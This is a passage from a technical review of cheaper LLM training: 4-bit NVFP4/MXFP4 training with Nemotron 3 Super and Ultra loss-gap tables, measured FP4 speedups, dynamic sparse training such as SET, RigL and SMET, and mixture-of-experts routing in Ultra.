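| MGSM | mathematics in several languages | 81.87 | 85.53 |
| HumanEval+ | programming | 59.93 | 57.43 |
| MBPP+ | programming | 59.11 | 55.91 |
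| ARC Challenge | science questions | 91.81 | 91.81 |
| HellaSwag | common sense | 83.83 | 83.09 |
| OpenBookQA | common sense | 47.60 | 47.40 |
| PIQA | physical common sense | 82.64 | 82.70 |
| Winogrande | common sense | 80.58 | 78.77 |

The 4-bit model did better on five tests, worse on eight and the same on one, and the average difference rounds to 0.00. Its lower scores on both programming tests may be noise. Agrusa and colleagues used the same 4-bit recipe to train each of two smaller models three times, and the average programming scores of the repeats differed by 6–7%, about as much as those of the two copies here.

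This noise also makes equal scores weak evidence about the effect of a 1.5% loss gap. If closing the gap takes about a third more compute, that compute must improve the model somewhat, but probably by less than these tests can detect. Loss is a more sensitive measure. When NVIDIA trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens, the final loss was about 1.5% higher with NVFP4 than with BF16, and about 2.5% higher with the coarser MXFP4 format. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4. For a 1% gap, Kaplan's law predicts 22% more compute and the Chinchilla law about 50% at a loss of 2.0, so the measured 36% lies between them. That figure may slightly overstate the compute needed, because adding tokens without enlarging the model is not the most efficient way to lower the loss.

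### Nemotron 3 Super and Ultra

NVIDIA then used NVFP4 for models it intended to release. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 120 billion parameters, about 12 billion of them active for each token. NVIDIA trained it on 25 trillion tokens in roughly a million updates. According to *Stage 0*, NVIDIA's guide to the pretraining, the whole run was on B200 GPUs.

Super keeps the attention projections and several smaller parts in BF16, in addition to the parts that NVIDIA's recipe always exempts. One kind of layer uses 8 bits because too many of its values rounded to zero in smaller tests.

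The number of weight gradients that were exactly zero also grew during training, until they covered 7% of the parameters. In Nemotron 3 Nano, a 30-billion-parameter relative of Super, NVIDIA found about three times as many zeros with NVFP4 as with BF16 after 1 trillion tokens. A BF16 run reached the same count only after 10 trillion tokens or more, so low precision seems to speed up something that also happens without it. The zeros appear because the weights in a 16 × 16 tile share a scale. Some tiles span strong and weak channels of an expert, and the weak values round to zero. Switching the model back to BF16 returned the count to normal.

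NVIDIA tested whether 4-bit arithmetic was limiting Super's performance by switching a copy to 8 bits at 19 trillion tokens and training it to 20.6 trillion. The loss improved but the benchmark scores did not, so NVIDIA finished the main run in NVFP4.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes what NVIDIA believes is the largest NVFP4 training run so far. The model has 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active per token, and trained on 20 trillion tokens. The formula C = 6ND, with only the active parameters counted, gives a rough size for each run:

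| Run | Parameters (active) | Tokens | Operations | Format | Loss gap | Basis of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA 12B | 12B (12B) | 10T | 0.7 × 10²⁴ | NVFP4 | just above 1.5% | full FP8 run |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 120B (12B) | 25T | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | NVFP4 | size not given | late switch to 8 bits |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671B (37B) | 14.8T | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | FP8 | below 0.25% | BF16 runs of smaller models |
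| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550B (55B) | 20T | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | NVFP4 | below 0.4% on average | short BF16 branches |

Ultra is at frontier scale in parameters and tokens, but its training used about two thirds of the 10²⁵ operations that mark the bottom of NVIDIA's range for frontier models.

A second Ultra run in BF16 would have cost more than the original, so NVIDIA used a cheaper test. It took checkpoints from 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, switched all tensors to BF16, and trained each copy on 74 billion more tokens. Each branch cost less than 0.4% of the run's tokens. NVIDIA then compared the branches' training loss with that of the 4-bit run:

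| Branch starts at | Loss gap over the first 5 billion tokens | Loss gap over the last 5 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 trillion tokens | 0.27% | 0.33% |
| 10 trillion tokens | 0.28% | 0.34% |
| 16 trillion tokens | 0.25% | 0.03% |

Rounding can raise the loss in two ways. It makes each prediction slightly worse, an effect that disappears when the model runs in BF16. Over trillions of tokens, it can also lead training to worse weights than BF16 would have produced. NVIDIA had found on earlier models that switching to BF16 closes most of the loss gap with high-precision training, so a branch that switches to BF16 partway through can stand in for a full BF16 run.

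The substitute is imperfect because every branch starts from weights trained in 4-bit, and 74 billion tokens may not be enough to undo the effects of that training. In the branches from 5 and 10 trillion tokens, the gap was still growing when the test ended. No branch covers the final phase, when the learning rate falls and when the 12-billion-parameter model's gap widened most. The 0.03% figure is not reassuring either, since the loss was diverging in both formats by then. The true gap is probably larger than 0.4%, but how much larger is unknown.

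### The two divergences in the Ultra run

Ultra's training loss diverged twice. Near 8 trillion tokens, the loss and the size of the weight gradients suddenly rose together. Engineers had switched the running total of the output layer's gradient from FP32 to BF16 to reduce communication, and NVIDIA traced the problem to this change.

Ultra has two extra prediction heads that learn to predict tokens further ahead. They share the output layer with the main head, but each has a weight of only 0.05 in the loss, so their gradients are small compared with the main head's. BF16 loses small numbers when it adds them to large ones. Near 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.008 apart, so 1 + 0.003 rounds back to 1. The extra heads' contribution was almost entirely lost, and the loss of one of them spiked before the main loss did. Training became stable again after NVIDIA went back to an earlier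 checkpoint and restored FP32. The instability came from a sum in 16-bit precision, not from the 4-bit multiplications.

The divergence near 16 trillion tokens remains unexplained. Switching every layer to BF16 did not stop it, but returning to the 15-trillion-token checkpoint and lowering the learning rate from there helped. NVIDIA shortened the planned run and finished at 20 trillion tokens.

The researchers found two symptoms but did not find the cause. In the first mixture-of-experts layer, the busiest expert received about 5 times its even share of tokens early in training and about 12 times by 12 trillion tokens, while in the median layer the busiest expert stayed near 1.2 times its share. Activations in the early layers also began to grow larger at around 7.5 trillion tokens and spiked at around 11 trillion, which had not happened in Super.

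The BF16 branch shows that 4-bit rounding in the last steps before the divergence did not cause it, but slow damage from earlier rounding is harder to rule out. The branch started from weights that had already been through 16 trillion tokens of 4-bit training, and the activations had been spiking for about 5 trillion of those. If rounding had gradually made the model unstable, changing the format that late would not have prevented the divergence. But Super trained on 25 trillion tokens in NVFP4 without diverging, so long 4-bit training is not enough on its own to cause divergence. Running the 5-trillion-token branch in BF16 all the way to 16 trillion would have tested whether rounding did slow damage, but it would have taken more than half the compute of the whole run.

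### Recipes compared over a trillion tokens

Agrusa and colleagues compared 4-bit recipes with BF16 runs of equal length, which avoids the weakness of the branch test. They trained an 8-billion-parameter dense model and Nemotron 3 Nano, which has 3 billion active parameters, on up to 1 trillion tokens each. Their own recipe, Mosaic NVFP4, combines MS-EDEN with Four Over Six and keeps the last 15% of the network in BF16.

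Mosaic finished with a loss gap to BF16 below 1.2% on the 8-billion-parameter model and below 0.81% on Nano. NVIDIA's 2025 recipe, which Super and Ultra also follow, had gaps 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points larger, respectively. Three repeats of the same recipe differed by at most 0.06% in training loss, so the improvement is much larger than the variation between runs. The two recipes were indistinguishable on most benchmarks. Both recipes' gaps to BF16 widened while the learning rate was falling, as the 12-billion-parameter model's had.

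NVIDIA's recipe ended with a loss nearly 1.2% above BF16's on Nano, a mixture-of-experts model from the same family as Ultra, compared with less than 0.4% in Ultra's branch test. The gap may shrink as models grow, or the branch test may miss much of it. Under Kaplan's law, closing a 1.2% gap takes about 27% more compute, compared with 8% for a 0.4% gap.

The ranking of the recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and the weaker ones often looked better at first. Agrusa and colleagues suggest that random differences in the Hadamard signs, ordinary training noise and different speeds of convergence may explain this. A short test can identify a recipe that fails outright, but not which of two working recipes is better. This weakens much of the evidence for new techniques, including Panferov and colleagues' runs, which stopped at 38 billion tokens, and the UE5M3 run, which stopped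 at 189 billion.

The 8-billion-parameter model with every linear layer in NVFP4 failed even later, after about 300 billion tokens. But in a newer run, reported in *Dory1.0-4B*, Fishman, Sun and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 4.5 trillion tokens in NVFP4 without exempting the first or last layers. This model is smaller, and it rescales the signals inside the network to a fixed length at every layer, which may prevent the large values that cause trouble in the final layers of other models. The team also switched to BF16 for the last 1.5 trillion tokens, when the learning rate had barely begun to fall.

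### Runs outside NVIDIA

The long 4-bit runs described so far are all NVIDIA's. Zhang and colleagues, at Zhejiang Lab in China, kept the arithmetic of their 671-billion-parameter run in FP8, though storing activations in FP4 cut peak activation memory by 14.8%. They mention rumours that OpenAI trained its open model GPT-OSS-120B in FP4, but say no public documentation of its training exists. *DeepSeek V4 Infra* (2026), a blog post about the engineering of DeepSeek-V4, reports that DeepSeek rounded the expert weights to MXFP4 during training so that the finished model would tolerate 4 bits. This lowers the cost of using the model, but not of training it.

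AMD, which also makes AI chips, has tested MXFP4 training on a much shorter run. In *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 20-billion-parameter mixture of experts to a target validation loss of 3.34. They simulated MXFP4 on chips that compute in higher precision, so the experiment measures accuracy but not speed. With NVIDIA's techniques alone, MXFP4 needed 20% more steps than BF16 to reach the target.

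Part of the problem was oscillation. When a master weight lies near the boundary between two FP4 values, tiny updates can flip the rounded weight back and forth. The team looked for such weights every 200 steps and moved them to the nearest FP4 value, which reduced the overhead to 5%. They measured validation loss only every 768 steps, and the 5% overhead equals one such interval, so the true overhead could be somewhat smaller or larger. The run also lasted only about 2 billion tokens, far fewer than Agrusa and colleagues' rankings took to settle.

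The AMD team also tried three techniques that made individual matrix products more accurate, but none improved training. The accuracy of a single product evidently predicts the final loss poorly, which is another reason to do long training runs.

### Measured speed and what remains of it

NVIDIA's GB200 chips have a peak speed four times as high in FP4 as in BF16, and the newer GB300 chips six times. Hu (2026), in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, measured the speedup when training an 8-billion-parameter model of the Llama 3 type on GB200 chips. The model processed 18,812 tokens per second per GPU in BF16. With NVFP4 in every transformer block, using NVIDIA's standard software, it processed 27,622, or 1.47 times as many.

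A fourfold speedup on 43% of the BF16 running time, with the rest unchanged, would give the same result, an overall speedup of about 1.5 times. Before each FP4 product, the chip has to find the scales, round and pack the values, and arrange them differently for the forward and backward passes. Ordinary software does this in separate steps that write to memory and read back. NVFP4 also needs the largest value of the whole matrix, so packing can't start until every part of the chip has sent its maximum.

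Hu wrote custom routines that merge these steps with the matrix products. They work best with MXFP4, whose scales depend only on 32 neighbouring values. The fastest version reached 37,877 tokens per second, 2.01 times the BF16 speed. That ratio slightly overstates the gain, because the BF16 run recomputed more activations to save memory.

The loss gap reduces these gains. Dividing each speedup by the extra compute that Kaplan's law requires to close the gap gives a net speedup. Hu measured the gap on the last training batch and also on a fixed set of validation text, and both versions are in the table:

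| Path | Tokens per second per GPU | Speedup | Training-loss gap | Net speedup | Validation-loss gap | Net speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 18,812 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
| NVFP4, all blocks | 27,622 | 1.47 | 1.34% | 1.13 | 0.42% | 1.35 |
| NVFP4, last four blocks in BF16 | 27,078 | 1.44 | 0.87% | 1.21 | 0.30% | 1.36 |
| Custom MXFP4 with Hadamard transform | 37,247 | 1.98 | 2.11% | 1.30 | −0.30% | 2.10 |
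| Custom MXFP4 without it | 37,877 | 2.01 | 6.53% | 0.57 | 6.70% | 0.55 |

The fastest path is worse than BF16 overall because it would need about three and a half times the compute to reach the same loss. Adding the Hadamard transform reduces the speed by less than 2% and removes most of the gap. Whether that version cuts the training cost by 23% or by about half depends on which loss figure one trusts, and each path was run only once.

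Hu's results are better evidence about speed than about loss. The runs ended at 160 billion tokens, before the learning rate had started to fall. Both custom MXFP4 paths and the all-NVFP4 path quantize every transformer block, and Agrusa and colleagues' fully quantized model diverged only after almost twice as many tokens, so Hu's runs may have been too short to show the same problem. Longer runs give a more cautious estimate. If NVFP4 with some BF16 layers is 1.44 times as fast, the net speedup is 1.13 with the 1.2% loss gap of the 8-billion-parameter Mosaic run, 1.22 with Nano's 0.81%, and 1.33 with the 0.4% from Ultra's branches. These figures combine results from different models, and nobody measured Mosaic's speed, but a net saving of about 10–25% of chip time seems reasonable.

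Production speedups can be smaller than Hu's. Fishman and colleagues report that training Dory in NVFP4 was about 20% faster end to end than in BF16. At that speedup, a loss gap of just over 0.9% would cancel the gain.

The electricity saved depends on how much power the chips draw in each format. If the power stayed the same, a speedup of 1.44 would cut the energy per token by 31%, and a net speedup of 1.21 would cut the energy needed to reach a given loss by 17%. Moving fewer bits would increase the saving, but a chip that spends less time waiting may draw more power, which would shrink it. Determining which effect is larger requires measuring power in runs that reach the same loss.

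## Training with most weights set to zero

Unlike lower-precision numbers, weight sparsity reduces the number of operations. A weight of zero adds nothing to a layer's output, so a chip can skip the zeros if it has a list of their positions. The sparsity level S is the fraction of weights that are zero, so a 75% sparse layer has one nonzero weight for every three zeros.

If all three matrix products skip the zeros, a 75% sparse layer takes 1.5 operations per token for each position in its weight matrix instead of six, a fourfold reduction, and an 87.5% sparse layer takes 0.75, an eightfold reduction. The reduction is smaller for a whole model because attention products contain no weights and developers usually keep the output layer dense. If such parts account for 10% of the dense model's arithmetic, 75% sparsity cuts total arithmetic 3.1-fold and 87.5% sparsity cuts it 4.7-fold.

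### Pruning, fixed masks and dynamic sparse training

Pruning removes weights from a trained network, usually the ones closest to zero. The pruned network takes less compute to run, but the developer still has to do the dense training first. Gradual pruning spreads the removal over the training run, so that later updates can skip the zeros. Frantar, Riquelme and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models*, compared the two on image models. When they included the original dense training, gradual pruning from scratch needed a quarter of the data or less to reach the same quality.

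A fixed mask determines before training which weights are zero, and those weights stay zero throughout. Every update then takes little compute, but the choice of connections uses no information about the task. Dynamic sparse training also starts sparse and keeps the number of active weights constant, but during training it changes which weights are active.

### One drop-and-regrow cycle

A layer with 16 weights at 75% sparsity might have four active weights, 0.8, −0.5, 0.3 and −0.02, while the other twelve positions are zero. The software drops −0.02, because removing the weight closest to zero barely changes the output. It then activates one of the empty positions to bring the layer back to four active weights. The new weight starts at zero, so it doesn't affect the output until the next update changes it.

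Mocanu, Mocanu and colleagues (2017), in *Scalable Training of Artificial Neural Networks with Adaptive Sparse Connectivity*, introduced this cycle as sparse evolutionary training (SET), which picks the new position at random. They replaced 30% of the active weights after every pass through the data. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photos, a simple network with about 1% of the weights beat its dense counterpart.

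RigL, which Evci, Gale and colleagues (2019) presented in *Rigging the Lottery*, uses the gradient to pick which position to activate. A zero weight still has a gradient, because Wgrad, the product that gives the weight gradients, does not involve the weights. If the gradients at three empty positions are 0.01, −0.04 and 0.11, and the rest are smaller, RigL activates the position with 0.11, where a small change lowers the loss fastest. This requires a dense Wgrad product, but only once every 100 updates, which adds about 1% to the operations at 80% sparsity.

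Evci and colleagues tested the methods on ResNet-50, an image classifier, at 80% sparsity:

| Method | Accuracy | Training operations relative to dense |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 76.8% | 1.00 |
| Fixed random mask | 70.6% | 0.23 |
| Smaller dense network | 72.1% | 0.20 |
| SET | 72.9% | 0.23 |
| RigL | 74.6% | 0.23 |
| Gradual pruning | 75.6% | 0.56 |
| RigL, five times as many updates | 76.6% | 1.14 |

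RigL was the most accurate method at about a quarter of the dense network's training operations, but it needed 14% more operations than the dense network to come within 0.2 points of its accuracy. These counts assume hardware that skips every zero.

### Equal parameters and equal compute

A 75% sparse model with 1 billion active weights has the same layer sizes as a dense model with 4 billion weights. It should do worse than that model and better than a dense model with 1 billion, so how good sparsity looks depends heavily on which dense model is the baseline. The comparison also depends on training length. In an example from Frantar and colleagues, a developer trains a model for 100,000 steps and then prunes half of its weights. The fair comparison is with a dense model half the size, trained for 200,000 steps plus enough extra steps to match the compute used for pruning.

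"Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models" covers 48 language models and 112 image models with up to 85 million nonzero weights. The models were pruned gradually between 25% and 75% of the way through training. A 75% sparse language model matched a dense model that had 2.16 times as many nonzero weights and was trained on the same data. Each nonzero weight therefore contributes more in a sparse model than in a dense one, presumably because the positions of the zeros also carry information.

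This does not mean that training is cheaper. Gradual pruning starts with the full dense layout, so a run that ends with N active weights costs more than training a dense model with N weights. Frantar and colleagues give a formula for that cost, which assumes that the hardware skips each zero as soon as it appears. Dividing the cost by the size of the matching dense model shows whether pruning pays:

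| Sparsity level | Size of the matching dense model | Cost of the pruning run | Cost relative to the matching dense run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.59 N | 1.38 N | 14% lower |
| 75% | 2.16 N | 2.13 N | 2% lower |
| 87.5% | 2.63 N | 3.63 N | 38% higher |

At 75% sparsity, the two amounts of compute are almost the same. *The Journey Matters* (Jin, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) reached the same conclusion by testing 80 pruning schedules on models that started with 58 to 468 million weights. It found that the final loss depends on the average number of active weights over the run. That average also sets the number of operations, so a sparse run and a dense run with the same compute reach about the same loss. However, the sparse run ends with a smaller model. At 80% sparsity, it has half as many weights as the dense model that matches it, so it takes less compute to run.

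### Sparse language models in 2026

Dynamic sparse training has no dense phase, so it could save operations where gradual pruning does not. Two studies from overlapping teams tested it on language models in 2026.

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity*, found that the loss jumped every time the software activated new weights. They traced the jumps to Adam, the usual optimizer for language models. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Both start at zero and are too small at first, so Adam scales them up early in training. By the time a new weight appears late in the run, Adam no longer applies that correction. With the standard settings, the weight's first update is

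(1 − 0.9) / √(1 − 0.999) = 3.16

times the learning rate, however small its gradient. Weights that have trained for a long time typically move by less than one learning rate per update.

The team's method, SMET, restarts the correction for each new weight and raises its learning rate from zero over ten updates. It also multiplies the learning rate for the whole model by 1/√(1 − S), because a sparse layer has fewer inputs per unit and needs larger steps to change its output as much. The researchers trained a 350-million-parameter Llama-style model on 2.6 billion tokens and measured its perplexity, which is lower for better models:

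| Sparsity level | Fixed mask | RigL | SET | SET with gentler start for new weights | SMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22.90 | 25.75 | 24.71 | 22.52 | 21.61 |
| 70% | 23.55 | 27.83 | 26.38 | 24.08 | 22.93 |
| 80% | 25.40 | 28.85 | 27.87 | 25.59 | 23.93 |
| 90% | 27.44 | 29.90 | 28.96 | 27.67 | 25.85 |

Without the fixes, both SET and RigL did worse than a mask that never changed, whereas on ResNet-50 they did better. The gentler start only brought SET level with the fixed mask. SMET's lead over that mask came from combining the gentler start with the higher learning rate. If the fixed-mask runs used the ordinary rate, some of that lead may come from the learning rate rather than from moving the weights.

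SMET nearly matched dense models with the same layer sizes. At 1 billion parameters and 13.1 billion tokens, its perplexity was 15.61, compared with 15.56 for dense training, a loss gap of about 0.1%. The results table does not give the sparsity level of these runs, so it is unclear how many operations SMET saved in exchange for that gap. The baseline results also come from an earlier paper. In a separate test at several sparsity levels, the gap to dense training shrank as models grew from 130 million to 1 billion parameters, which is encouraging for larger models.

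Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Data Is Scarce*, studied what happens when a developer runs out of new text and has to repeat it. They trained 500 Llama-style models on up to 2.6 billion unique tokens, repeated up to 16 times, at sparsity levels from zero to 93.75%. The largest models in the main set had the layer sizes of a 1.92-billion-parameter dense model. The sparse models were sparse throughout training, and the team used SET because RigL performed about as well but needed nearly twice as much computation.

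The learning rate again made a large difference. On the 1.92-billion-parameter layout, the best rate was four times the dense one at 75% sparsity and eight times at 87.5%, which suggests a factor of 1/(1 − S):

| Sparsity level | Active weights | Best learning rate relative to dense | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.92 billion | 1 | 17.40 |
| 75% | 0.48 billion | 4 | 17.19 |
| 87.5% | 0.24 billion | 8 | 18.26 |

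Xiao and colleagues' rule gives factors of only 2 and 2.8. The published sweep tried only learning rates within about 20% of the best ones, so it does not test the other rule. Under either rule, a sparse model trained with a dense model's learning rate is at a disadvantage, and older comparisons that reused dense settings may have understated what sparse models can do.

The 75% sparse model had a quarter of the dense model's weights and did slightly better. But these runs used only 5.2 billion tokens, or 2.7 per weight for the dense model, and the Chinchilla study recommended about 20. The dense model was far too large for its data, so a smaller one might have done nearly as well with much less compute.

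Wu and colleagues' scaling law allows a fairer comparison. It multiplies the part of the loss that depends on the number of active weights N by a factor F that depends only on sparsity:

F(S) = (1 − S)^(−0.0097) − 0.273 · S^0.847, with the model-size term equal to A · F(S) / N^0.327,

where A is a constant. At 75% sparsity F is 0.80. A dense model needs 0.80^(−1/0.327), or about 2.0, times as many weights to lower its loss by the same amount. Frantar and colleagues' figure was 2.16, so two different training methods give sparse weights about the same value. The costs differ, though. Wu's sparse models have N active weights throughout, and if the chip skips every zero, they take half the operations of the dense model that they match.

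The study's headline saving is larger, at eight to ten times fewer operations, but it applies only when training repeats the same text. Each further pass teaches the model less. According to the fitted law, sixteen passes are worth about 5.3 passes over fresh text for a dense model and 7.1 for a 50% sparse one. On 1.3 billion unique tokens, a dense model needs 2.6 billion weights to reach its lowest loss. A model with about 60% sparsity and 0.68 billion active weights reaches the same loss with an eighth of the operations, or about a third if operations on the zeros are counted.

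That comparison favors sparsity because a dense model near its best possible loss needs a lot of compute for each tiny improvement, so even a small advantage in loss translates into a large multiple in compute. Other ways to keep a dense model from overfitting, such as stronger regularization, could also narrow the difference. The saving may still matter in practice if developers run short of good text.

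Wu and colleagues checked their law on models with up to 7.68 billion weights in the dense layout, in runs of up to 41.6 billion tokens. Nemotron 3 Ultra trained on about 480 times as many tokens. Wu and colleagues extrapolated their savings for datasets of 13 and 130 billion unique tokens. Jin and colleagues' largest run took 4.5 × 10²⁰ operations, about 1/15,000 of Ultra's total.

### Scattered zeros on a GPU

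Many sparse experiments save no operations. The software stores the full matrix and multiplies it by a mask of zeros and ones, so the GPU still performs the multiplications by zero. Jin and colleagues used this method and say they could not demonstrate computational savings. At 80% sparsity, their actual compute could be up to five times the figure they report.

To skip the zeros, the software must store the position of each active weight along with its value. Positions take space, and they do not shrink when the values do. With 16 bits per position, or alternatively one bit for every place in the matrix to mark whether it is active, a 75% sparse matrix takes this much memory per place:

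| Format of the weights | Dense | Sparse, 16-bit positions | Sparse, one-bit map |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 2.00 bytes | 1.00 bytes | 0.63 bytes |
| FP8 | 1.00 bytes | 0.75 bytes | 0.38 bytes |
| FP4 | 0.50 bytes | 0.63 bytes | 0.25 bytes |

In FP4, the sparse matrix with stored positions is larger than the dense one. The one-bit map is compact, but the chip has to decode it to match each weight with its input.

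Memory access is the other problem. A dense product reads neighbouring numbers in a fixed order, so one wide read from memory feeds many multipliers at once. Scattered weights need inputs from scattered addresses, so some multipliers sit idle while others work. Since moving data uses more energy than arithmetic, a method that removes multiplications but makes memory access less regular may save little electricity.

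In the backward pass, Wgrad multiplies the layer's inputs by its error signals, and sparse weights do not make either of these sparse. Saving work there means computing only selected entries of the result, which GPU matrix units do not do well.

In the earlier comparison, a 75% sparse model with 1 billion active weights, and so a 4-billion-weight layout, matched a dense model of about 2 billion. On a chip that multiplies the zeros, the sparse run takes twice as much computation as the dense run. The chip must process the sparse layout twice as fast as a dense one of the same shape to finish in the same time. Xiao and colleagues measured speedups for a finished 1-billion-parameter model, with zeros arranged in blocks of 64 to help the hardware. The model ran about 1.3 times as fast at 70% sparsity and 1.6 times as fast at 95%. Speedups proportional to the reduction in operations would have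 been 3.3 and 20. Training is harder to speed up than running a finished model, because of Wgrad.

SMET saves memory during training because it stores gradients and optimizer averages only for active weights. This can let a model fit on fewer chips, even if each update takes as long as before.

### Zeros in regular patterns

One remedy is to place the zeros in a regular pattern that hardware can locate easily. In the 2-in-4 pattern, every group of four neighbouring weights has at most two nonzero weights. The software keeps 0.9 and −0.6 from the group 0.9, −0.05, 0.3, −0.6, because they are the two largest in magnitude. Each kept weight's position within its group takes two bits to store, and recent NVIDIA GPUs have circuits that use this pattern to double the peak speed of a matrix product.

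The pattern loses little accuracy compared with freely placed zeros at 50% sparsity, but much more at 75%. Frantar and colleagues found that a 2-in-4 language model performs as well as a dense model that has 1.56 times as many nonzero weights, close to the 1.59 times for freely placed zeros. For 1-in-4 the figure is 1.62, far below the 2.16 for freely placed zeros, so going from 2-in-4 to 1-in-4 brings almost no further benefit.

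Training as a whole speeds up by less than a factor of two. Dgrad groups the weights along the other dimension, where all four neighbours may be active. If only the forward product runs twice as fast, the three products together take 2.5 units of time instead of 3, a speedup of 1.2. A 2-in-4 model needs a speedup of at least 2 / 1.56 = 1.28 to train faster than the dense model it matches. A mask that satisfies the pattern in both directions would raise the speedup to 1.5, but it would restrict more tightly which weights can stay.

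Other patterns keep or remove larger pieces. Xiao and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model at 90% sparsity, and using blocks of 32 weights raised perplexity by about one point compared with scattered zeros. *Dynamic Sparse Training of Diagonally Sparse Networks* (2025) keeps whole diagonals of the matrix. Its GPU code runs faster than standard sparse routines with the same number of active weights, and it reached lower perplexity than other dynamic sparse methods on two small GPT-2 models. Mixture of experts removes the largest pieces, skipping entire dense sub-networks for each token.

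### Chips built for sparsity, and the case against the hardware

Cerebras, an American company, makes chips the size of a silicon wafer. Each chip has many small cores with their own memory beside them, so a core can skip individual zeros without fetching data from far away. In 2022 the company reported that a sparse GPT-style model matched a dense model that had about five times as many weights. That advantage is more than twice the one Frantar and colleagues found.

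Frantar and colleagues point out that the sparse model trained on more than five times as much data. Their law reproduces the result, predicting a loss of 1.48 for a model with 200 million active weights and 100 billion tokens, and 1.54 for a dense model with 1 billion weights and 20 billion tokens. The product of weights and tokens is the same for both, so even a chip that skipped every zero from the first update would do as much arithmetic for the sparse model as for the dense one, though the finished sparse model would be much smaller.

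OpenAI trained the sparsest language models to make them easier to interpret, not to save compute. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025) trained models on Python code with as few as one in a thousand weights nonzero. With so few connections, a researcher can trace how a model performs a simple task. For example, the part that decides whether to close a string with a single or double quote has 12 nodes and 9 connections. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), also uses such models to study how networks work.

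These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Part of the reason is the training method, which updates every weight with Adam and then sets all but the largest to zero, so the gradients and the optimizer's averages stay dense. Many neurons also stop responding to any input during training, which wastes more compute. And when only one weight in a thousand is active, the weight matrices are a thousand times the size of their active part, so much of the compute may go to multiplying zeros.

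Gao and colleagues nevertheless expect that even with better engineering, networks with scattered nonzero weights are "unlikely to ever approach the efficiency of dense networks".

Many sparse-training researchers blame the chips instead. Evci and colleagues pointed to missing hardware and software support in their 2019 paper, and Jin and colleagues gave the same reason in 2025 for being unable to show savings. On this view, GPUs are fast at dense products because their makers spent years optimizing for them, and no one has done comparable work for sparse methods. Frantar and colleagues present their scaling law partly as a reason to build hardware and software support for sparsity.

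The argument has some force, because Wu and colleagues' results imply that a 75% sparse model needs only half the operations of the dense model it matches. But perfect hardware could save at most half in that comparison, and a real chip would need extra circuits to decode the positions of the nonzero weights and route inputs to the right multipliers. Low precision makes this trade worse, because an FP4 multiplier is so small that the circuits for finding its inputs could easily use more energy than the multiplication they avoid.

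## Running only part of the model for each token

In a transformer layer, attention lets each token draw on earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token on its own. A mixture of experts replaces the feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. It therefore skips whole dense matrices instead of scattered individual weights. Sparse attention similarly skips most of the comparisons between tokens.

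### The router

A small matrix called the router scores every expert for the current token. Suppose four experts score 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, and the model uses the top two. Experts 1 and 2 process the token, and the layer adds their outputs with weights 0.9 and 0.6. Experts 3 and 4 don't run, so they have no effect on the output and the backward pass skips them too.

Under this rule, the router can send most tokens to a few experts. To correct for this, DeepSeek's models add a bias to each expert's score before picking the top experts. After every update, the software lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises the bias of underused ones. If expert 2's bias falls to −0.15, its selection score drops to 0.45 and the token goes to experts 1 and 3. The layer still weights their outputs by the original scores, 0.9 and 0.5. The model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) also reads images, and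 it keeps separate biases for text and image tokens because the total load can be balanced even when the load from each kind of token is not.

Many models add a shared expert that processes every token, so that the routed experts don't all have to learn the same common knowledge. The earlier models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also use a fixed function of the token's identity, instead of a learned router, to pick the experts in the first few layers.

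### Total and active parameters in Nemotron 3 Ultra

The total parameters of a mixture of experts are all its weights, and the active parameters are those used to process one token. NVIDIA's Ultra has 550 billion total and 55 billion active parameters. Each of its mixture-of-experts layers has one shared expert and 512 routed experts, of which the router picks 22 for each token.

The layer first compresses each token from 8,192 numbers to 2,048, and it expands the experts' combined output back to 8,192 afterwards. An expert consists of a 2,048 × 5,120 matrix and a 5,120 × 2,048 matrix, which together hold about 21 million weights. The dimensions in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* give these totals for one layer:

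| Part of the layer | Weights stored (millions) | Weights used per token (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 512 routed experts | 10,737 | 461 |
| Shared expert | 168 | 168 |
| Compression and expansion | 34 | 34 |
| Router | 4 | 4 |
| Whole layer | 10,943 | 667 |

Each token uses 4.3% of a layer's routed experts and about 6% of the layer's weights. The 490 idle experts in each layer hold 10.3 billion weights, so the 495 billion inactive parameters would fill about 48 such layers. Those layers account for about 32 billion of the 55 billion active parameters. The rest are in parts that run for every token, such as attention.

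Ultra takes about 330 billion operations per training token by the formula C = 6ND, counting only active parameters in N. A dense model with 550 billion parameters would take ten times as many. That ratio overstates the saving, because a dense model of that size would probably reach a lower loss.

### Dense blocks and scattered zeros

For Ultra, the software records 22 expert numbers per token instead of the position of every active weight. It groups the tokens by expert, gathers each group into a matrix, and multiplies it by the expert's complete weights. All three products of backpropagation are then dense, including Wgrad, which was hard to speed up when the zeros were scattered.

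The choice of which weights to use also changes with every token, whereas a mask of zeros is the same for all inputs. Other tokens use the weights that one token skips, so training can improve every weight.

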